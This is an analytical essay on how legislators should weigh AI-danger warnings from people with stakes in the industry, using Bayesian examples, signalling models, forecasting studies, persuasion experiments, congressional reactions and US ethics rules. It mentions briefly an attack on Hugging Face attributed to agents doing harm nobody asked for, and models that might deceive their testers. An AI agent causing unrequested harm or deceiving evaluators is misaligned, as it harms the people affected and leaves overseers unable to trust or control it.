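Track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could not tell whether the prediction was right, but anyone there on the day will be able to. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, novices can infer that she knows something they don't.

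Policymakers will be able to check Amodei's 2025 prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs against employment figures by 2030. His claim that a swarm of agents *could* take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is much harder to check, because if nothing happens, he can still say that it could have. Policymakers who want to test an adviser should ask for predictions that could be proved wrong, and write them down.

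### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a stake should matter. The numbers that go into this example are invented. A senator thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger from the next generation of AI is high. An adviser then warns her that it is. Her new belief should be

P(high | warning) = P(warning | high) × P(high) / [P(warning | high) × P(high) + P(warning | low) × P(low)].

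Suppose the danger is high in 200 of 1,000 situations like the senator's and low in the other 800. A neutral adviser warns in 80% of the high-danger cases and 20% of the low-danger ones. He gives 160 correct warnings and 160 false alarms, so his warning should raise her estimate of the chance of high danger from 20% to 50%. An adviser who gains by warning does so in 95% of the high-danger cases and 80% of the low-danger ones. He gives 190 correct warnings and 640 false alarms, so his warning should raise her estimate only to about 23%. An adviser who loses by warning does so in 40% of the high-danger cases and 4% of the low-danger ones. He gives 80 correct warnings and 32 false alarms, so his warning should raise her estimate to about 71%.

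| Adviser | Warns if danger is high | Warns if danger is low | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Gains by warning | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 4% | 71% | 14% |

If the senator discounts the warning because the adviser gains by giving it, her estimate of the probability of danger falls from 50% to close to the 20% she started with, but not below it. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the adviser gave it more often when the danger was low than when it was high. If he warned in 30% of dangerous cases and 60% of safe ones, for example, her estimate should fall from 20% to 11%.

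One version of the distraction theory comes close to this. A company might talk freely about extinction while it was sure that extinction was remote, then go quiet once the danger became real enough for governments to act. Nobody has produced evidence of this pattern, and Altman did the opposite in September 2026 by endorsing Amodei's call to slow down after the attack on Hugging Face.

The same arithmetic applies to people who play the danger down. Huang would lose customers if governments slowed AI, so he resembles the adviser who loses by warning. His reassurances should lower the senator's belief only from 20% to 14%. If Yudkowsky announced that a new model was safe, the senator should give his statement much more weight.

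Yudkowsky also illustrates a problem unrelated to money. If an adviser would always warn her or always reassure her, whatever the facts, his testimony leaves her estimate at 20%, even if he is honest and owns no shares. A settled view can therefore make testimony less informative than a financial stake does, but it doesn't weaken an argument she can check.

Nobody knows Amodei's false-alarm rate, meaning how often he would warn about AI if it were safe. His critics think he would warn anyway, and his defenders think he would have too much to lose by doing so. Evidence of how he acted when warnings hurt or helped his interests bears directly on this disagreement.

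### Mixed motives and long lists of signatures

Amodei's warning could lead to a slowdown that ruins Anthropic or to rules that protect it. If these two prospects influence him about equally, he resembles the neutral adviser. But the senator may not know which influences him more.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he gains or loses by warning. The right answer is then about 29%, well below 47%, the midpoint between 23% and 71%. Advisers who gain by warning do it much more often, so they give about 88% of the warnings she would hear.

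She can do better by judging his claims one at a time. A claim that AI is speeding up its own development might excite investors as much as it alarms regulators, so she should look for outside confirmation. OpenAI's admission about its agents deserves nearly full weight because it exposed the company to investigation and embarrassment.

Adding more advisers helps only if they aren't repeating one another. If two neutral advisers reach the same conclusion independently, the senator should move to 80%. If the second believes whatever the first believes, she should stay at 50%. Goldman proved the general rule with Bayes' theorem. Once X has given a warning, Y's agreement adds something only if

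P(Y agrees | X warns, danger high) > P(Y agrees | X warns, danger low).

Even if Y follows X only 40% of the time, his agreement is no evidence that X is right if he is equally likely to follow X when X is wrong. If he agrees in 90% of the cases where X is right and 60% of those where X is wrong, his agreement should raise a listener's confidence that X is right from 50% to 60%.

Goldman describes two ways that a second person's agreement can add evidence for a belief. The second person may have reached the belief separately, such as through his own experiment, or he may have checked the first person's reasons for missed flaws and found none. Some of the roughly 1,300 employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter had seen different models fail at different companies, so their agreement adds some evidence. But many had read the same essays before they chose the same career, so the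 letter is much stronger evidence than one opinion and far weaker than 1,300 independent ones.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. It seems too hasty to ignore followers altogether, because they choose whom to follow. If they prefer people with good records, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable, even when no follower has checked the leader's latest claim. But a senator who can look up the leader's record herself learns little more from the number of followers.

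### What a biased adviser can still convey

A listener who applies Bayes' rule takes an adviser's habits as given. Economists have also asked what the adviser would choose to say if he knew his listener was allowing for his bias. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled an adviser who knows more than the decision maker and wants a somewhat different decision. They found that he can still convey some information, but only in broad categories.

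A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The senator wants her response to match the danger, and the adviser wants it 10 points stronger. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones. If she believed his exact numbers, he would report 60 whenever he saw 50. She would learn to subtract 10, he would add more, and his numbers would become useless.

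The adviser can, however, truthfully tell her whether the danger is below or above 30. She responds at the middle of the range he reports, which is 15 for the lower range and 65 for the higher one. If the danger is exactly 30, he wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. If the danger is lower, he prefers 15, and if it is higher, he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

When the adviser wants a response only 2 points stronger than the senator does, he can convey as many as five levels of danger. When the gap is 25 points or more, he can convey nothing. The senator's decisions improve as their aims come closer, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating.

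This is a reason to take the general message of an adviser with a stake in the issue more seriously than his exact figures. When Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and Geoffrey Irving puts it at 50%, a legislator can learn that both are very worried, but she should not base a cost-benefit analysis on the difference between their estimates.

A biased adviser can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker should sometimes seek out advice slanted towards what she already favours, even if it is no easier to get than other advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and explained that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

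Suppose the senator in the earlier example, which used invented figures, dislikes regulation and will vote for costly limits on AI only if she puts the chance of high danger above 60%. A warning from the neutral adviser brings her estimate to 50%, so his advice can never change her vote. A warning from the adviser who stands to lose from it brings her estimate to 71%, which is enough to change her vote. A senator like her should therefore ask Huang or LeCun what evidence would make them support a limit, and listen carefully if they ever say they have seen it.

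A policymaker can also consult advisers whose interests conflict. *Strategic Communication Games* finds that, in one model with two advisers, the decision maker can learn everything the advisers know if and only if their biases are opposed. Amodei and Huang disagree about how fast AI should advance, so a policymaker could learn a lot about that question by hearing from both. But both need strong demand for AI, so she would learn much less from their agreement that it will transform the economy.

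All of this assumes that speakers face no penalty for lying and that nobody can check their claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with others in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Compulsory incident reports and audited tests would move AI companies closer to the second kind of model, and a legislator could then treat a missing result as a bad sign. She would have to allow for gaps that may be innocent. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report, saying that rivals could have used them.

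### Right about AI and wrong about steering it

An adviser's stake in an issue affects how often he would raise a false alarm. His record is evidence about his judgement, but judgement can be good on one subject and poor on another, so a policymaker has to assess his record separately for each kind of claim.

Several advocates predicted AI's capabilities well. Sutskever and Amodei bet on larger neural networks before most of the field did, and Open Philanthropy saw in 2017 how important OpenAI might become. They have been much worse at steering the companies. Open Philanthropy had a seat on OpenAI's board but could not steer the company. Amodei, who had hoped that AI companies would cooperate, founded another competitor, Anthropic, which later dropped a central safety commitment. These advocates repeatedly underestimated commercial pressure, including the pressure on themselves.

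If a hydrologist correctly predicts a flood but then designs a levee that fails, the town should believe her next forecast and hire someone else to build the levee. Policymakers can likewise give the advocates' account of the danger most of the weight they otherwise would, and their proposed remedies somewhat less. They should have much less confidence in a plan that depends on Anthropic guiding its rivals by example. Amodei's failures would count much less against a law that gave government inspectors the power to halt a training run, because its success would not depend on his influence.

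The advocates' good record on capabilities is also limited as evidence about risk. Predicting that larger models would write better computer code is different from predicting that they would escape human control. The attack on Hugging Face fits the warnings about agents that do harm nobody asked for, but a few incidents do not show that advocates can predict extinction. People also hear most from those whose predictions came true. A fair test would use predictions that advisers recorded at the time, including the ones that failed.

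Past failures can even make an adviser more useful, if he understands them. Someone who can explain in detail why OpenAI's board could not remove Altman knows something about designing oversight. An adviser who proposes the same arrangement again probably hasn't understood why it failed.

### Whether experts exaggerate the dangers of their own field

Some critics discount the warnings because, they say, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown that experts overestimate the dangers of their own field. Big Think points out that his findings about expert predictions come from fields such as intelligence, geopolitics and social science, and that it isn't clear whether they apply to AI.

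The closest match to the claim is a tournament that Tetlock helped run from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

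The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts doesn't show which group was wrong, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. If the experts are right, the superforecasters underestimated the danger.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a reason for suspicion. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where errors might soon embarrass them. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback is far off. But neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, so the superforecasters on the other side may have had the same weakness.

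Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests a general outlook rather than exaggeration confined to their own field. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the results, one commenter noted that selection could also work the other way, because a forecaster who came to fear AI might leave forecasting to work on AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* mentions the worry that superforecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting the end of the world.

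By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the shorter-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts underestimated it less. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

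The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. These results don't show who is right about extinction, because accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

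Mizrahi concludes in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. This is a reason to be cautious about an expert's exact probability of extinction, and equally about the critic's.

### Hypocrisy and the standing to condemn

People who call Amodei a hypocrite may mean that he has no right to give the warning, whether or not it is true. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, examine attacks of this kind, in which a critic claims that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for him to take a particular view.

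In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can lose the standing to condemn a wrong if they have done something similar or share responsibility for it. He began with an Israeli ambassador who had told BBC radio that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen did not argue that such attacks were acceptable.

By this standard, Amodei may have little standing to scold OpenAI for racing. But warning people is different from condemning them. If the man who drilled the hole in Torres's boat shouts that water is coming in, he has no business blaming the other passengers for carelessness, but they should still check for a leak. His complicity doesn't affect how much water there is, and he probably knows better than anyone where the hole is.

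Critics may also lack standing themselves. A later reply to Cohen, also titled *Casting the first stone*, argues that his own condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and motivated by anger, so he had no standing to voice it. Trump, who launched Stargate and has bought shares in Nvidia, would have trouble passing Cohen's test when he attacks Amodei for building AI. Congress could spend a long time deciding who has standing to speak without learning anything about what AI will do.

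Hypocrisy can be indirect evidence about whether a warning is true, if it reveals what the speaker really believes. If Amodei's conduct showed that he privately thought AI was safe, his public warnings would not be evidence of danger, and his private opinion would be some evidence of safety, because he is well informed.

Continuing to build AI doesn't by itself show that Amodei disbelieves his own warnings. Someone who thinks the danger is small will probably keep building, but so will someone who thinks it is large and that his rivals would build something worse. Amodei can sincerely hold the second view even if it is mistaken or convenient. Building AI would be strong evidence of disbelief only if people who sincerely feared it rarely built it, and Anthropic's founders said they feared AI and gave this reason for building it.

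A better test is how a company responds to a rule that would also bind its rivals, because the excuse that others would go ahead anyway is then much weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed such a rule in California's SB 1047. They may have had honest objections to its details, but they could hardly claim that it would have put a less careful American company ahead. Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret, since Amodei asks for a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, while his company's draft bill would let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances. If Congress proposed a binding limit on every developer and Anthropic lobbied against it without offering a workable alternative, fear of worse rivals would no longer explain its behaviour.

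## How listeners respond to warnings from people who share responsibility

Few listeners will use Bayes' rule when Amodei tells them that his own industry is dangerous. Psychologists have hardly studied how people respond to such warnings about AI, but they have studied the similar case of climate researchers who tell others to save energy while wasting it at home.

### Climate researchers with big houses

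*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) describes an experiment in which 3,646 Americans, recruited online in May 2017, were asked to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He advises his audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport, and he recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Then somebody asks about his own energy use. About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that he has a modest home and a low energy bill. The rest read that he has a large home and a high bill, and hasn't bought efficient appliances.

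Participants then responded to six statements about his credibility, and the team combined their answers into a score from −1 to +1. The researcher with the modest home averaged +0.51 and the one with the large home +0.07. The same comparison in the team's first study, published in 2016, gave +0.55 and 0.00. The effect appeared both among people who cared a lot about climate change and among those who cared less.

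Part of this large drop reflects participants noticing the hypocrisy, because one of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. If every participant had moved from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone, the score would have fallen by 0.33, three-quarters of the actual drop. The score is therefore a weaker measure of how much else they held against him.

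The large home lowered support for his policies much less than it lowered opinions of him. On a five-point scale, support fell by about 0.2 points for five of the policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

Attari and colleagues also report that 26 of the 34 people who gave the researcher very low credibility scores opposed his carbon tax, while 69 of the 81 who gave him very high scores supported it. This contrast is much starker, probably in part because people who already disliked carbon taxes thought less of a man who recommended one. Only the description of his home was randomly assigned, so the 0.2 points are a better measure of the effect of his hypocrisy.

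The survey also asked whether climate change is happening, but the team used the answers to explain people's other responses and did not test whether the speaker's conduct had changed those answers. The experiment is therefore evidence about how hypocrisy affects people's responses to a speaker's recommendations, but not about whether it also makes them doubt that the problem is real.

#### Whether reform restores credibility

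In another experiment, 1,772 people read about a researcher who had once flown a lot or used a lot of energy at home. Some read that he had not changed, others that he had partly reformed, and the rest that he had reformed completely. People gave the unreformed researcher low credibility, but they found him about as credible as a researcher with a small carbon footprint if he had reformed either partly or completely.

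If listeners respond to AI warnings the same way, they will probably forgive Coxon, who quit, more readily than Amodei, who still runs Anthropic. They may also forgive too easily. The partly reformed researcher regained most of his credibility just by buying efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat, and an AI company might win back trust with an equally modest gesture.

Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that participants minded a researcher's waste at home more than flying, although flying adds much more to the researcher's footprint. Attari's team suggests that people may excuse the flights as part of the job. Amodei makes a similar excuse when he says that a careful company has to stay at the frontier.

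The comparison with AI is imperfect. The climate researcher asks other people to make sacrifices that he avoids, whereas Amodei asks for rules that would bind his own company. But the researcher doesn't get rich by heating his house, and one house has almost no effect on the climate.

The participants also leaned left, with about 40% calling themselves liberal or extremely liberal and 14% conservative or extremely conservative, and they reported only opinions and intentions. The best evidence on behaviour comes from solar power. Sparkman (2019) notes that advocates without solar panels of their own seem less credible and recruit fewer residents. In the 2018 field study behind this finding, by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues, organisers who had installed panels recruited about 63% more residents than those who hadn't. The organisers chose whether to install panels, so those who did may also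 have been keener and worked harder.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Older research suggests that a compromised speaker can be very persuasive when he argues against his own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument about the power of the courts and attributed it to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

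In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a politician's speech that took the side of the environment against a company. Some learned that he had a background in business or was speaking to a pro-business audience, so they expected him to defend the company. The speech persuaded them more than it persuaded people who had expected him to side with the environment. The researchers suggested that listeners can attribute an expected position to the speaker's background or audience, but are more likely to conclude that the facts led him to an unexpected one.

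Researchers have distinguished two kinds of bias that listeners expect from a speaker. The speaker's background may have distorted their understanding of the facts, or they may know the facts and shade them to please the audience. Listeners thought a speaker was less sincere if they suspected the second kind. An advocate's settled view resembles the first kind, while critics who accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture are alleging the second.

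Listeners know that a criminal would prefer weaker courts, but they disagree about whether a slowdown in AI development would hurt Anthropic. As a result, some hear its warnings as an admission against its own interest, while others hear them as marketing.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The obvious remedy is to have speakers disclose their interests so listeners can adjust. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and send them a suggestion. The experimenters paid guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. They told some guessers that their adviser was paid for high guesses.

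| The adviser gained from | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by nearly $3 more than those who didn't. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses ended up higher than without disclosure. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice, and that they may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener.

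If Amodei opened his testimony by listing his shares, senators might therefore discount his advice too little, and he might feel entitled to press his case harder. But the guessers had one anonymous adviser and no way to check him, whereas Congress can call a rival witness and remember who misled it. Advisers may also behave better if they can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that having to disclose a conflict of interest led most advisers to refuse it when they had a choice.

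### What the public thinks about AI's messengers

In a survey the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

People who distrust AI companies seem more likely to support restraining them. In a nationally representative 2023 survey analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support slowing AI down or banning advanced systems, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a study in which people with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let them regulate themselves. These are correlations, and the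 2023 survey predates the events of 2026. But they suggest that a campaign to discredit Altman and Amodei could increase public support for regulation, which is the opposite of what Sacks wants.

None of these surveys shows whether people would be more likely to believe a warning from a founder, a university scientist or a former employee. Testing that would require giving the same warning to randomly assigned groups and changing only the speaker. There seems to be no published experiment of that kind on AI and extinction.

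#### A talk at Harvard

The closest evidence is a survey from March 2026, when Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about their book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and audience questions.

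About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, six lowering it and 54 leaving it the same. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

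This audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more willing than most to believe it. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

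The study also had no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject or a talk by someone who thinks AI is safe. Some of the rise could therefore have come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to please the speaker, rather than from Soares's argument. The speaker and the moderator ran the study, so both had an interest in the result, although they acknowledge most of these limits.

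Even a perfect version would provide little evidence about how shared responsibility affects listeners, because Soares has never run an AI company and nobody in the audience heard the same case from Amodei.

### How members of Congress reacted

Experiments on the public may not apply to legislators. The volunteers had nothing at stake and heard one stranger once, whereas a senator has staff, donors, a party leader and long experience of lobbyists. Attari's team cites research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. Statements by members of Congress in September 2026 are more direct evidence, though only of what they were willing to say in public.

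Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that Republican senators dismissed the warnings as a "blatant money grab", in the headline's words. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott said businesses were always asking him to regulate them when he was governor of Florida, which meant they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. John Kennedy of Louisiana instead blamed AI's developers for the public backlash and called them "terrible marketers", according to Washington Examiner's *John Kennedy knocks AI executives' messaging failures*.

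Sacks suggested another motive, fear of lawsuits. The L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) quotes a post in which he told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. This accusation supports part of the warning, because a company has little reason to fear those lawsuits unless such an attack is possible.

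Other Republicans judged the warnings by the speakers' conduct, much as participants in the climate experiments did. Troy Downing, a congressman from Montana and former technology entrepreneur, said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, so "there's something else going on there." *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) relays his remarks from Fox News Digital. Scott thought people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them.

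Bernie Sanders, by contrast, cited AI developers' warnings as his reason for a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Common Dreams quotes him saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Former Secretary of State Hillary Clinton interpreted the AI leaders' message as "Stop us before something really bad happens." Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained that even the industry wanted regulation while Speaker Johnson didn't care.

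Eagly's explanation fits this split quite well. Someone who expects AI companies to praise their products will be struck when the companies call those products dangerous. Scott expected big companies to ask for protective rules, so the warnings sounded familiar to him. But politics explains much of the split too. Sanders had been warning about AI before Coxon resigned, and few Republicans wanted to contradict Trump. Sanders also went well beyond what Amodei had asked for, so he was citing the executives' warnings without following their policy advice.

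Distrust of the speaker did not always decide how seriously a member of Congress took the danger. About two weeks before Raw Story published his "rent-seeking" remark, Cruz said on the television programme *The View*, "This is scary stuff." Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar also hoped to make progress on a bill about catastrophic risks. He may have been telling each audience what it wanted to hear, or, like Greer, he may have both feared the technology and distrusted the companies.

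Some members of Congress gave more weight to what AI systems had done than to what anyone said about them. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, cited recent "warning shots" and feared a "Chernobyl moment". Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, joined the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in proposing standards that would let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks and cut off suspicious ones.

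Not every Democrat believed the insiders. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), an anonymous senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member objected to the claim itself, so a speaker with no responsibility for the AI race would have met the same response.

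Judging by the order of events, the messenger may have mattered. Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action. Most of the reported accusations about motives came later, after Amodei and Altman had joined in. This is what we would expect from the climate experiments, since Coxon had stopped building AI and the two executives had not. However, Trump called the danger a hoax in the same few days, so Republicans may have been reacting to him more than to the change of messenger.

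## How governments have assigned advisory roles on AI

A senator who distrusts Amodei can ignore him, but an official who fills an advisory post has to apply rules. Those rules usually concern what a person owns, and almost never whether he helped start the AI race.

### The American rules

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch officials to take part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of their spouse, minor children or employer. The law also covers part-time outside experts appointed as special government employees, who may work up to 130 days a year. Officials with a conflict can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or ask for a waiver. The person who appointed them may grant a waiver after judging that the stake is too small to affect the integrity of their work.

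The phrase "particular matter" covers a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at one industry, but not a broad policy that affects many different interests. An official with Nvidia shares could not decide on Nvidia's export licence, but might lawfully help write a national AI strategy that made those shares more valuable. The law exempts the president and vice president, so Trump needs no waiver for his AI shares.

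The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency seeks advice from a group that includes anyone other than full-time federal officials. The group must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", its meetings are normally open, and the agency must keep special interests from unduly influencing its advice. Courts have been reluctant to enforce the balance rule, because judges have no obvious way to decide which points of view an AI committee needs. An agency can also appoint someone to represent an industry. Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, doesn't apply to that person, because everyone expects a representative to speak for the industry.

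An adviser who helped to create the danger breaks neither law, provided that he has sold his shares and left the company.

### Witnesses before legislators

Congress chooses its own witnesses, and neither law applies to them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for about 15 hours in total. Eight of them worked for technology companies, including Altman and Amodei, and Leach lists another five, including Yoshua Bengio, as having partial or past ties to the industry. The remaining eight were mostly academics and media executives. No witness represented a trade union or consumer group. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her list of witnesses supports a weaker claim.

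The senators relied on questions to reveal conflicts of interest. In May 2023 Altman told Senator John Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, but it later emerged that he had a small indirect stake through an investment fund. Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI regulator, which would oversee OpenAI. Altman said he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked who else could run the regulator, Altman offered to send names.

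Leach worries less about such offers than about assumptions that senators picked up from the industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies developing it are serving American values. Altman, for instance, said OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, named curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, although two of that day's three witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for one.

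She shows that senators and executives talked alike, but that doesn't show that the executives persuaded the senators. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle. Nvidia's chief scientist used the same image two hearings later, so Booker can't have got it from him. The hearings also provide little evidence that risk advocates have captured Congress. Bengio and Russell had a prominent platform, but the chairman still dismissed the remedy they had endorsed.

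The subcommittee devoted its last hearing, in September 2024, to former insiders such as Helen Toner, who had been an OpenAI director, and William Saunders, who had been an engineer there. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council heard from both former and current staff. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Coxon said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then told the council that they were focused on safety.

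Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company representative to quantify the risk in the worst case. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". I think Dwyer's answer was better than Menin allowed, because such percentages mean so little. Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin could have learned more by asking to see that case for OpenAI's latest model.

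Hearing both sides together helps because each can contradict the other in front of the legislators, but it doesn't replace disclosure. Coxon worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic and still holds his OpenAI shares, and council members needed to know that as much as they needed to know who employed Dwyer. One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers part of the fines companies pay for breaking the law. This might bring more of them forward, but it would also give former employees a financial interest in finding violations, when their main advantage as witnesses is that they have little to gain.

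### Appointments in Washington

#### Paul Christiano

In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new office for testing advanced models. He had helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. When he joined the government, he stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors but has no shares from which it can profit.

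VentureBeat reported before the appointment that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because they feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. This objection concerned his settled beliefs, so he could not have resolved it by selling assets. The best reply is that very few people knew as much as he did about how advanced models might deceive their testers, and that other scientists could check a test he had designed.

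In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models, and by November 2026 Christiano was a director of OpenAI. Nothing suggests that he treated the company leniently. But section 208 applies only to officials who are negotiating a future job or have already arranged one, so it doesn't cover an official who knows that the companies he tests might one day offer him a position.

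#### The Homeland Security board

The same month, the Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member board on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Its members included Altman, Amodei, Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The five executives kept their shares and their jobs while serving on the board.

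Critics complained that the companies would be advising on their own supervision and that developers of open models had no seat. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary who chose the members, replied that the companies understood the board was not there to develop their business. Nobody could enforce that promise about motives. A stronger defence was that the board could only advise, and mostly on how airports and utilities should use AI. Its main product was a set of voluntary recommendations, published in November 2024. Congress lets the department exempt such boards from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so even the balance of members was left to Mayorkas's judgment. The Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

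#### David Sacks

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. He and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, and he agreed to sell stakes in several AI companies. The White House then gave him waivers for his remaining holdings.

The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through his firm, in November 2025. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The public version of his waivers did not give the value of his remaining stakes. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. He had given up a lot, but he was still helping to set policy for an industry in which he had hundreds of investments.

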